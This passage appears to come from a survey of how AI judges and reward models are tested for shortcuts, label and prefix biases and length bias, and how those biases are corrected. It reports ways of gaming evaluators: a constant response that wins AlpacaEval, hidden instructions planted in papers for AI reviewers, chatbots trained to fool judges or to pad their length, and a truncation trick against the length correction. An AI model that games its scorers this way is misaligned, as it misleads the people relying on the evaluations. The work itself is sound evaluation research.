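For every pair of translations of the same sentence, the last method checks whether the difference between the metric's scores matches the difference between people's scores. The source-only sentinel gives both translations the same score, so its difference is always zero and it gets no credit.

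The source-only sentinel still reached 42.9% pairwise accuracy, because it rates every pair as a tie and people had scored about that share of the pairs equally. BLEU did hardly better at 43.1%, and the best metric got 54.2%.

DiIanni and Deutsch, who devised the last method, treat the candidate-only sentinel's low rank as evidence in favour of the method. This argument is weaker than the one about the source-only sentinel, which plainly belongs at the bottom. The candidate-only sentinel can detect clumsy German, so it deserves some credit, but nobody knows how much.

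Pairwise accuracy on preference pairs avoids the source-only problem because both responses answer the same prompt. A scorer that saw only the prompt would tie on every pair and get 50%. The problem is more likely to affect evaluations of AI judges when researchers compute one correlation or AUC over answers to many different questions, which is partly why length did so well in the X-ray study.

### Removing the question from a reward model

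Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four already trained reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were based on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers deleted the question, the first half of the working, the last half, or everything except the final answer. In other tests, they changed the numbers in the question or replaced it with the question from a different problem.

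They plotted how far each change moved the smaller Skywork model's scores but didn't give averages. Deleting the question generally moved the scores least. Of the deletions, leaving only the final answer moved them most. Changing the numbers in the question moved them more than deleting it, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

The table shows the effect on best-of-N sampling as the share of problems solved, averaged over four problem sets, when the reward model chose from 16 solutions (Skywork) or 8 (Llama). The first column of figures is for a solution chosen without a reward model.

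| Reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scoring the whole solution | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, scoring each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models still produced 71% to 93% of the improvement they produced with it. The Llama figures are more informative because the Skywork models improved results by only two or three points even with the question, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. For three of the four models, removing the last half of the working reduced the improvement more than removing the question did.

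Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check solutions for internal consistency without really understanding the problem. The first part is plausible, but deleting the question is a weak test of the second, because a written solution usually includes the numbers in the problem and states what is to be found. A maths teacher could catch most of the arithmetic mistakes without seeing the question, and could often guess what it was.

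The results with the wrong question even count in the models' favour. When the question shown is the wrong one, every candidate solution is incorrect. A perfect checker would reject them all and have no basis for choosing among them, so its results should fall to about the level of having no reward model. That is almost exactly what happened with both Llama models and the larger Skywork model, so they must have been using the question. Only the smaller Skywork model kept much of its improvement, about half.

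Ignoring the question does little harm in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates attempt the same problem. It could do more harm in training, because a chatbot rewarded by a scorer that ignores the question could learn to give a flawless solution to an easier problem than the one the user asked about.

### Title and summary against the full proposal

The hidden part was short in the maths test, but Sandström and Thelwall (2026) withheld most of the document in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* They used 142 applications for medical research fellowships in Sweden from 1994, which are public along with the expert panels' scores. Six open language models scored each proposal on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence. Each model did so five times with only the title and summary, and five times with the main text as well.

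Adding the main text made no clear difference. The highest correlation between a single model's scores and the panels' scores was 0.33, which Google's Gemma 3 reached from titles and summaries alone. The average across the models was 0.22. For the 26 proposals that two panels had scored, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62.

With 142 proposals, the true correlation behind the measured 0.33 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.47, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the main text. The result also has several possible explanations. A good summary contains the main idea and the methods, so relying on it isn't necessarily a flaw in a scorer. The main text may have held useful details that these models couldn't evaluate. The researchers had also removed personal information, so the panels may have been judging things that neither version contained, such as the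 applicant's reputation.

The models' scores reflect little that requires reading the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall call them guesses based on patterns, not evaluations in any meaningful sense, but still see a use for such scores in sorting applications. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already sends the lowest-scoring proposals to two experts for a quick look, and rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts also find it weak. A funder could check whether the language model is worth using in such a system by comparing it with a word count of the summary, which Sandström and Thelwall did not try.

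### One response to every question

A partial-input test can also let the judge see everything while the system being judged ignores the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues submitted the same response to every prompt in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The response had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length, though it should have been close to zero because the response had nothing to do with any of the prompts.

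This was a deliberate attack on the judge, using text that ordinary chatbots don't produce by accident, so it's a different kind of evidence from the hypothesis-only results. The 86.5% win rate shows that a system could score high on that benchmark without answering anything, but it doesn't show that the judge usually ignored the question when it compared ordinary responses.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo from 2023. Developers now have much stronger judges, so the figure is weak evidence of how the same response would do today. A stronger judge isn't necessarily safe, though, because an attacker can write a new response aimed at it. Anyone who runs a benchmark can at least enter a few constant responses and check that they lose.

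### What can a partial-input test prove?

A dataset can pass a partial-input test and still be easy to cheat on. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D and contradiction if it contained F, and the other code words worked similarly. A model that sees only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can get every label right from the code words alone.

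Real data contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model got 70.1% on SNLI. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had looked hard. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying, and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in photo captions are usually smiling. For a reward model, the words that a response shares with the question are a similar clue. Hiding the question removes that clue, so a partial-input test can't detect it.

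The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that a model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. Someone shown only the giveaways has to use them, but someone who sees the full examples may learn to do the task properly.

To find out which had happened, they took examples that simple models could solve from clues and edited the context so that the right label changed. For instance, they kept the hypothesis "a little girl is riding her ox in a desert" but changed the premise to move her from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. They made 600 of these examples, covering eight kinds of label change, and tested a model trained on the original data with nothing hidden.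 It got between 75% and 90% right for seven kinds of change, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. On the SNLI half of the examples, its accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so the model was using the premise, but the clues probably still influenced its answers.

AI judges similarly tend to favour the response they would have chosen with less information. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), judges chose between two responses, first without criteria and then with criteria that a user might set. On pairs where the criteria made the judge's first choice wrong, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.3% lower than on the other pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.5% lower. Difficulty explains some of that drop, because the pairs a judge got wrong the first time will also include some that are simply hard to judge.

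How much a model relies on a shortcut also depends on the data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled "neutral", so the paper measured how often models that had first given a different label changed their answer. Models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI the figure ranged from 47% to 82%, which means models often kept their answer after the evidence for it was removed. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, models given only part of the input did very well, yet models given the full input nearly always changed their answer after the swap.

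Higher accuracy didn't guarantee greater reliance on the premise. GPT-3 became more accurate on MultiNLI when its prompt included worked examples, but the share of verdicts it changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%. People who add examples to an AI judge's prompt could check for the same effect.

Elazar and colleagues swapped the premise instead of deleting it because deletion gives ambiguous results. A model that has always seen two sentences may behave oddly when it gets one, and that doesn't show how it normally uses the missing sentence. The same objection applies to deleting the question from a reward model. The wrong-question test is therefore the better guide among those Xu and colleagues ran, and it is also the one in which most of the models behaved as they should.

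Swapped examples can also serve as training data. When Elazar and colleagues added them to the training set, labelled "neutral", the share of swaps one model detected rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The mismatched pairs that Singhal and colleagues gave their reward models work on the same principle.

Even so, a model can pass a swap test by checking whether the two parts share any words, because random pairs rarely do. A maths reward model could detect nearly every swapped question by checking whether the question and the solution share any numbers, without checking the working.

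## Which shallow cues change the scores, and how is that shown?

A score can correlate with a shallow cue that has no effect on it. If an AI judge gives higher marks to longer answers, it may be rewarding length, or the longer answers may be better. A counterfactual test can distinguish these explanations by changing the cue, leaving the rest of the text alone and having the judge score it again.

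### How a counterfactual test works

Suppose an AI judge gives six answers scores out of 10. The three with headings get 9, 8 and 7, and the three without get 6, 5 and 4. The averages are three points apart, so headings seem to raise scores a lot.

If we now delete the headings from the first three answers and the judge marks them again, they score 8, 8 and 6.5, an average drop of half a point. If we add headings to the other three, they score 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5, an average gain of half a point. In this invented example, headings account for only half a point of the three-point gap between the two groups. The rest comes from something that tends to accompany headings, such as a more careful writer.

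A judge that chooses between two answers may also favour whichever comes first. To control for this, the researcher gives the two answers different labels, records the verdict, then swaps the labels without moving the answers. Any preference for the first answer affects both rounds, so subtracting one result from the other largely cancels it out.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs of answers labelled with made-up dates, 2025 for one answer in each pair and 1950 for the other. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025, but in only 42 when the dates were swapped, so the dates changed the verdict in at least 30 pairs.

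The true number of flipped verdicts may be higher. The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates it by subtracting one total from the other, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 40 verdicts moved towards the newer date and 10 moved away from it, the result would still be 30, although 50 verdicts had changed.

The hardest part of a counterfactual test is changing only one thing. Cutting an answer in half to test the effect of length usually removes content too. A label outside the answer is easy to change without altering the answer, but it is unlike most of a judge's usual input.

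### False labels on the same answers

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and 100 pairs of short stories. On the explanations, the shift towards the newer date was 30 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Gemini. On the stories, it was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

Labels describing the author also changed the scores. When one story was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, GPT-4o shifted 16 points towards the story labelled human, and Gemini shifted 22. On the explanations, GPT-4o favoured a supposed expert over an unknown source by 18 points. With only 100 pairs, a four-point shift could easily be due to chance, but the larger shifts probably weren't.

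A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of the shifts on the stories, in percentage points.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
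| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

GPT-4o's shifts for dates are identical in the two papers, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm them. The judges also favoured stories attributed to older authors, GPT-4o by 8 points and Claude 3 Haiku by 29. Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects with no consistent direction. All six judges are old models, and they differ so much that none of these figures is a safe guess for a current judge.

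Each verdict came with a short explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, no explanation mentioned a label. In the follow-up, two judges often mentioned labels on the factual questions, with Qwen3 mentioning the dates in 57% of its explanations and Gemma in 46%. Mentions were much rarer on the stories, where the highest rate was 13%, for Qwen3 on education.

A judge's explanations could also mention a label that had little effect on its choices. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen3's explanations mentioned the authors' ethnicity, yet swapping those labels shifted its choices by only three points. So reading the explanations would be a poor way to find out which labels influenced the verdicts.

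The test format may partly explain this. The prompt asked for the verdict before a brief reason, so the judge had already chosen when it wrote the reason. A judge that reasons at length before choosing might mention the labels more often.

It's also debatable whether a judge should ignore all of these labels. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right, so a person who believed the labels might prefer the same answers. This reasoning is much weaker for fiction. Qwen3 was given both stories to compare, and the author's education still shifted its choices by 74 points.

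### One sentence at the start of a response

Reward models can also respond strongly to a small insertion. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "I am a woman" to the start of responses. Their main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on comments from Reddit's legal advice forum, where the comment with more upvotes counts as preferred. Without an added statement, the model ranked 79% of the test pairs correctly.

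The first test compared copies of the same response that differed only in an added opening sentence. The reward model scored the copy that began "I am a woman" higher than the unaltered copy 98.8% of the time, and higher than a copy that began "I am a man" about 90% of the time. These figures show the direction of the bias but little about its size, because even a tiny bonus can decide every comparison between otherwise identical texts.

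To measure the size of the effect, Kumar and colleagues added the statement to only one of two different responses. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse response lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 61%, and adding it to the better one raised accuracy by 9 points. Adding "I am black" to the worse response lowered accuracy by 15 points. The statement often outweighed whatever had earned the other response its upvotes, but it didn't decide every case, despite the 98.8% figure.

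The preference seems to come mostly from the training data. Before training, different base models favoured different statements. After training on Reddit comments, they all favoured "woman" over "man" and ranked having no statement last. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference pairs, whose responses come from language models, ranked having no statement first.

Kumar and colleagues don't identify what in the Reddit comments led the models to do this. Perhaps comments that begin "I am a lawyer" attract upvotes, and the models learned to favour the opening words whatever followed them. That could explain why any such statement scored higher than none, but not why "woman" scored higher than "man".

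They also found a fairly easy remedy. They made extra copies of the training pairs with random statements added, kept the original labels, and retrained the Llama 2 model. The statements then had much less effect on its accuracy, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Training on the gender statements also weakened the effect of the racial ones, though by less than training on the racial ones directly.

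### Style, length and authorship

Every answer has a style, so style is a more natural cue than a false label. RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as RewardBench but varies the style and length of the responses, so the correct answer sometimes has the plainer style. Malik and colleagues give scores on both benchmarks for 14 of their own reward models, not counting three deliberately or unusually weak ones. All 14 scored 10 to 21 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench. Style isn't the only possible reason, because RM-Bench also tests for subtle errors.

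Splitting the results by style gives clearer evidence that style affects the scores. Before retraining, the reward model in *Patterning in Practice* did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

AI models also tended to give longer papers higher scores when they reviewed academic work. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found this in *MMReview*, for which they collected 240 papers from 17 fields, along with their human reviews. Over several ranges of length, the human scores didn't follow the same pattern.

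If longer papers were simply better, people's scores should show the same pattern as the AI reviewers' scores. The difference between them is therefore stronger evidence of a length bias than a correlation between length and AI scores alone. But nobody changed the papers' lengths, so the AI reviewers may have been responding to something else in longer papers, such as extra experiments, and giving it more credit than people do.

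Gao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's reviews of papers with and without their reference lists. This is close to a direct test of length, because removing the list shortens a paper without changing its argument. The average error in the model's step-by-step scores was almost the same either way, 3.70 points without references and 3.74 with them. But they report only the error, not whether the scores fell, so the result doesn't settle whether length affected the scores.

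In a counterfactual test of hidden instructions, researchers inserted invisible text telling the AI reviewer to be positive, then compared the scores with those for the unaltered papers. Qwen3-8B's score rose for 90% of the papers and ChatGPT-4o's for 36%, typically by one to two points out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose for 12% of papers and fell for 26%, perhaps because the model sometimes detected the hidden text and marked the paper down.

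Authorship is harder to test by editing, because changing which model wrote a response also changes the response. Malik and colleagues instead compared how reward models built on different language models ranked eight models' responses to each of 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same text.

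Differences in quality can't explain this, because every reward model ranked the same responses. The pattern also held when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. The effect was small, but it could matter on a benchmark where most responses come from one family of models.

### Finding cues that nobody suspected

These tests only work if someone already suspects a cue. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for unsuspected cues. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of responses that people had also judged. They excluded prompts with an objectively correct answer.

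The researchers used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using a few features from a set of 32. These features were numbers that did not have names yet.

To name a feature, the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the five pairs in which that feature was strongest and asked what distinguished the responses. One description was about fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it. A second language model applied each description to 100 other pairs, and they checked whether its answers matched the feature. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a judge or a person would choose a response, holding the other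 features and length constant.

Most of the highlighted differences between the AI judges and people are modest. When a response fulfilled an inappropriate request, GPT-5.1 and Claude gave it about six percentage points less credit than people did. All three AI judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the reverse.

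The method can also show that what looks like one bias is partly another. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did, which looks like a preference for its own family. But in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the responses differed in whether they refused an inappropriate request. Some of the apparent favouritism may be a preference for caution.

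The 32 features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Features from a network trained directly on those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of that network's 32 features had a description that passed the check. The responses therefore contain much more that predicts a judge's choice than has been described.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tried the method on legal and academic advice from Reddit, where GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes only about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Either Reddit users reward nearly the opposite of what GPT-5.1 rewards, or someone reversed the labels. This is worth checking before relying on those results.

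A regression on existing texts finds only correlations. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such correlations predict the effect of changing a feature. Five language models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, with no correct answer. They chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, and usually preferred the name that was more common among babies born in 2020.

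Blumer and colleagues fitted a regression to the choices, then built new pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others. The regression predicted the win rates in the new pairs well, with a correlation of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. On average, its predictions were off by about five percentage points for numbers and eight for names.

In the original comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini chose the multiple of ten only 37% of the time, but in the matched pairs, the reported win rate for multiples of ten was between 81% and 85%. Multiples of ten tend to have smaller digit sums, and the models tended to choose numbers with larger digit sums, which could have hidden a preference for round numbers. But Blumer and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and it's large enough that it might be an error.

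The wording of the question also mattered. Blumer and colleagues asked for a preference in 50 ways. When they asked which item the model would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose by alphabetical or numerical order. *The Silent Judge* used a single prompt template, so a different wording might have given different shifts.

Baby names and numbers are also far simpler than chatbot responses. A researcher can find two names that match on length, vowels and popularity, but two long answers differ in too many ways to be matched on all of them, so the close agreement between the regression and the matched pairs may not hold for longer texts.

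### Are inserted cues too artificial to matter?

Hardly anyone starts a legal answer with "I am a woman", and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their statements don't reflect how people normally write. Large effects from such cues might therefore be weak evidence of a scorer's everyday mistakes.

The effects in ordinary text look smaller than those of labels. Wedgwood and colleagues chose features on which judges and people differed, and the gaps they report on the general dataset are mostly around four to seven points. The label shifts in the table above range from 7 to 74 points. Both are differences in win rate, so they can be roughly compared, but the gaps measure how far a judge departs from people, not the feature's whole effect on the judge. A feature that influenced a judge and people equally would produce no gap, however strong its effect.

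For the same reason, the label studies need a human comparison. Neither showed the false labels to people, who might also defer to an expert or an educated author. If the labels changed people's scores just as much, they would still be a problem, but not a reason to trust people over the judge.

Some cues that seem artificial occur in practice. Researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real papers, which is why Gao and colleagues tested such instructions. Kumar and colleagues point out that a scorer can also receive information about a user's identity from earlier in a conversation or from a user profile. The effects may not be as large in practice as in the experiments, but a developer could check by testing these cues in the format the scorer would actually receive.

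### Training against a judge

A cue that is rare in ordinary text can become common once a chatbot trains on a scorer's verdicts. The responses of Li and colleagues' chatbot grew until they hit the length limit. Length is easy to notice, but other cues may be harder to spot.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained some chatbots on the verdicts of judges that reason before scoring and others on the verdicts of judges that don't, using tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. A separate "gold-standard" judge then gave much better scores to the chatbots trained with reasoning judges. This advantage depended on training the reasoning judges on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and on letting them reason at sufficient length.

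But training with the reasoning judges could also produce chatbots that were very good at exploiting judges. With enough training, a chatbot as small as Llama 3.1 8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, so using a more capable judge did not guarantee protection.

This also makes the reasoning judges' success harder to interpret. The gold-standard judge was a language model, so some of a chatbot's high scores could have come from exploiting that judge too. Human ratings of the same responses would help show how much of the improvement was real.

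## Is length a bias or a sign of quality?

An AI judge is wrong to favour longer answers only if readers don't want the extra text. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. The longer of two answers may be better because it includes boiling fresh water afterwards, or it may just use more words to describe the same three steps.

Some evidence supports the view that length is a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that current preference models choose longer responses even when their quality is no better. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

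Those who see length as a sign of quality can argue that a thorough answer needs more words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* proposes a way to remove the influence of length on reward models' scores, but also notes that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, offer a rule that both sides could mostly accept. Preferring a longer response is fine if its content is better, and counts as length bias if its content is the same or worse. To apply the rule, they rewrite a response at a different length without changing its meaning, for instance by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. If the reward model reverses its choice for more than half of the rewrites, they conclude that length drove the original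 choice. (They also call it implausible to prefer the shorter of two responses with the same content, though plenty of readers would.)

Rewriting can reveal a preference for padding, but it doesn't show how much readers value extra length that adds content, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### Splitting quality into two parts

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a response's quality rises with the sum of two things:

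quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers the qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the question. Longer responses usually have more information mass, but repeating a paragraph adds none.

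They tested desirability and information mass separately on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the responses. To vary desirability while keeping information mass about the same, they told GPT-4 to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose. They also made a version that was three copies of the normal response pasted together. All of these versions, even the tripled one, lost to the normal responses more often than they won. Asking GPT-4 for sound logic raised the win rate above 50%.

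Hu and colleagues varied the amount of information by asking for either concise or detailed responses. Against normal responses, the concise ones won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.8%. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly because longer responses contain more information.

The first experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't judge responses by length alone. But a response pasted three times is obviously defective, and a wordy introduction or a repeated conclusion would have been a harder test. The second experiment is weaker because the detailed responses were longer as well as more informative. Entropy also counts any new content, whether or not it is useful to the reader.

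Hu and colleagues also tested ten reward models, and all ten scored the detailed responses highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but by their own account it could be a preference for information.

They then built a length-matched win rate called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every prompt, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each response with the reference in the same range. People also voted on both kinds of comparison. The last row of the table is for responses to a prompt that asked GPT-4 to be relevant and logical as well as detailed.

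| GPT-4's responses | People, usual references | AI judge, usual references | People, matched references | AI judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People favoured the longer responses nearly as strongly as the AI judge did. Among human voters, the detailed responses' win rate fell from 61.6% to 56.0% when the lengths were matched, so matching removed roughly half of their lead over 50%. The judge was also closer to people on the matched comparisons, differing by about one point instead of three to five.

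Length matching has its own problems. The ranges are so wide that a 50-word response can be compared with a 190-word one, which may be partly why the concise responses still lost. The matched references are also different texts, and GPT-4 may write worse when it has to meet a word count.

Hu and colleagues also used matching to check whether preference training had improved a chatbot or only made it wordier. After direct preference optimisation, three sizes of the open chatbot TÜLU 2 wrote responses about 40% longer. Their win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual references and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against length-matched ones. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on writing longer responses than the references.

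### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval originally had no correction for length, because its developers had found that people also favoured longer responses. It then became a public leaderboard, and longer responses were an easy way to climb it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal responses was 64.3% when it was asked to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

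Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

P(chatbot preferred) = logistic[(θₘ − θᵦ) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψᵦ) · γ]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term is the difference in overall strength between the chatbot, m, and the baseline, b. In the second term, d is how much longer the chatbot's response is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The third term allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline, where γ is the difficulty.

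After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for each prompt and average the results. Suppose a chatbot is weaker than the baseline, with a first term of −0.4, but its response is one standard deviation longer and φ is 1. Tanh(1) is 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning, ignoring prompt difficulty, is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

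The adjusted win rate is an estimate of how often the judge would have preferred the chatbot if its responses had been as long as the baseline's. It is calculated with a formula, without shortening the responses or judging them again. If a chatbot's responses are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, there are few comparisons between responses of similar length to support the estimate, so it depends heavily on the formula being right.

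The adjustment made the leaderboard much harder to game with length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the two instructions moved to 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer to the 50% for its normal responses. An older GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open chatbots that wrote long answers fell eight. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

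Agreement with people also improved. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few chatbots, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The improvement also depends on which human ranking the AI judge is compared with. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with an Arena ranking from August 2024, which covered more chatbots. The correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. With a length-adjusted version of the same ranking, it rose from 0.917 to 0.969. So the correction mostly brings the AI judge closer to what people would prefer at equal length, and only slightly closer to how they actually voted.

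Hu and colleagues criticise the adjusted win rate for being far from human votes. For the three rows of the table above, it gives 35.2%, 54.1% and 49.4%, which differ from people's votes against the usual references by 24, 7 and 17 points. This is an unfair test, because the adjusted figure isn't meant to predict votes between responses of different lengths. Against people's votes on the matched comparisons, the errors are 6, 2 and 10 points. The 10-point error is still large. The regression estimates that the relevant, logical and detailed responses would do no better than normal ones at equal length, yet people chose them 59% of the time over references of similar length. If better reasoning and extra length nearly always occur together, a regression can easily attribute the effect of reasoning to length.

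A cheater can exploit this weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut a set of GPT-4 responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all the losses then came from very short responses, so the regression attributed the losses to length and removed them. This adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

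### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The same kind of adjustment means something different when the votes come from people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the site's ranking: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

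(A − B) / (A + B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and fitted the regression three times.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
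| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the common scale is standard deviations, as seems likely, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between two equally strong chatbots. An answer one standard deviation higher in lists would win 51%. Lists look much more important when the regression leaves out length, so most of their apparent effect came from answers with lists being longer.

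Adjusting for all four features lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first.

These coefficients describe human voters' choices, so they can't show on their own that those choices were wrong. LMSYS point out that length may correlate with quality. An answer to a reasoning question may be longer because it works through the problem step by step, which may also make it more accurate. The regression would count some of that benefit as style. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials that deliberately vary length and formatting, which could settle the matter.

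The site, now called Arena, later also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorted into five grades from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, and beat mildly negative ones in 65%. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and reward it for doing so. If that's right, adjusting for tone partly removes credit for following the user's instructions.

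Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) applies the same method to a ranking based on user votes, controlling for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for loading time is easier to justify than controlling for length, because loading time is not part of the text that voters are meant to judge.

### Taking length out of a reward model

A developer can also correct the scorer. The usual quick fix subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character or token. This assumes that the bias grows linearly with length, which two newer methods do not assume.

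FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict its rewards from the number of tokens alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly. Going from 50 tokens to 100 therefore raised the reward far more than going from 250 to 300. A fixed penalty per token would be too small for short responses or too large for long ones.

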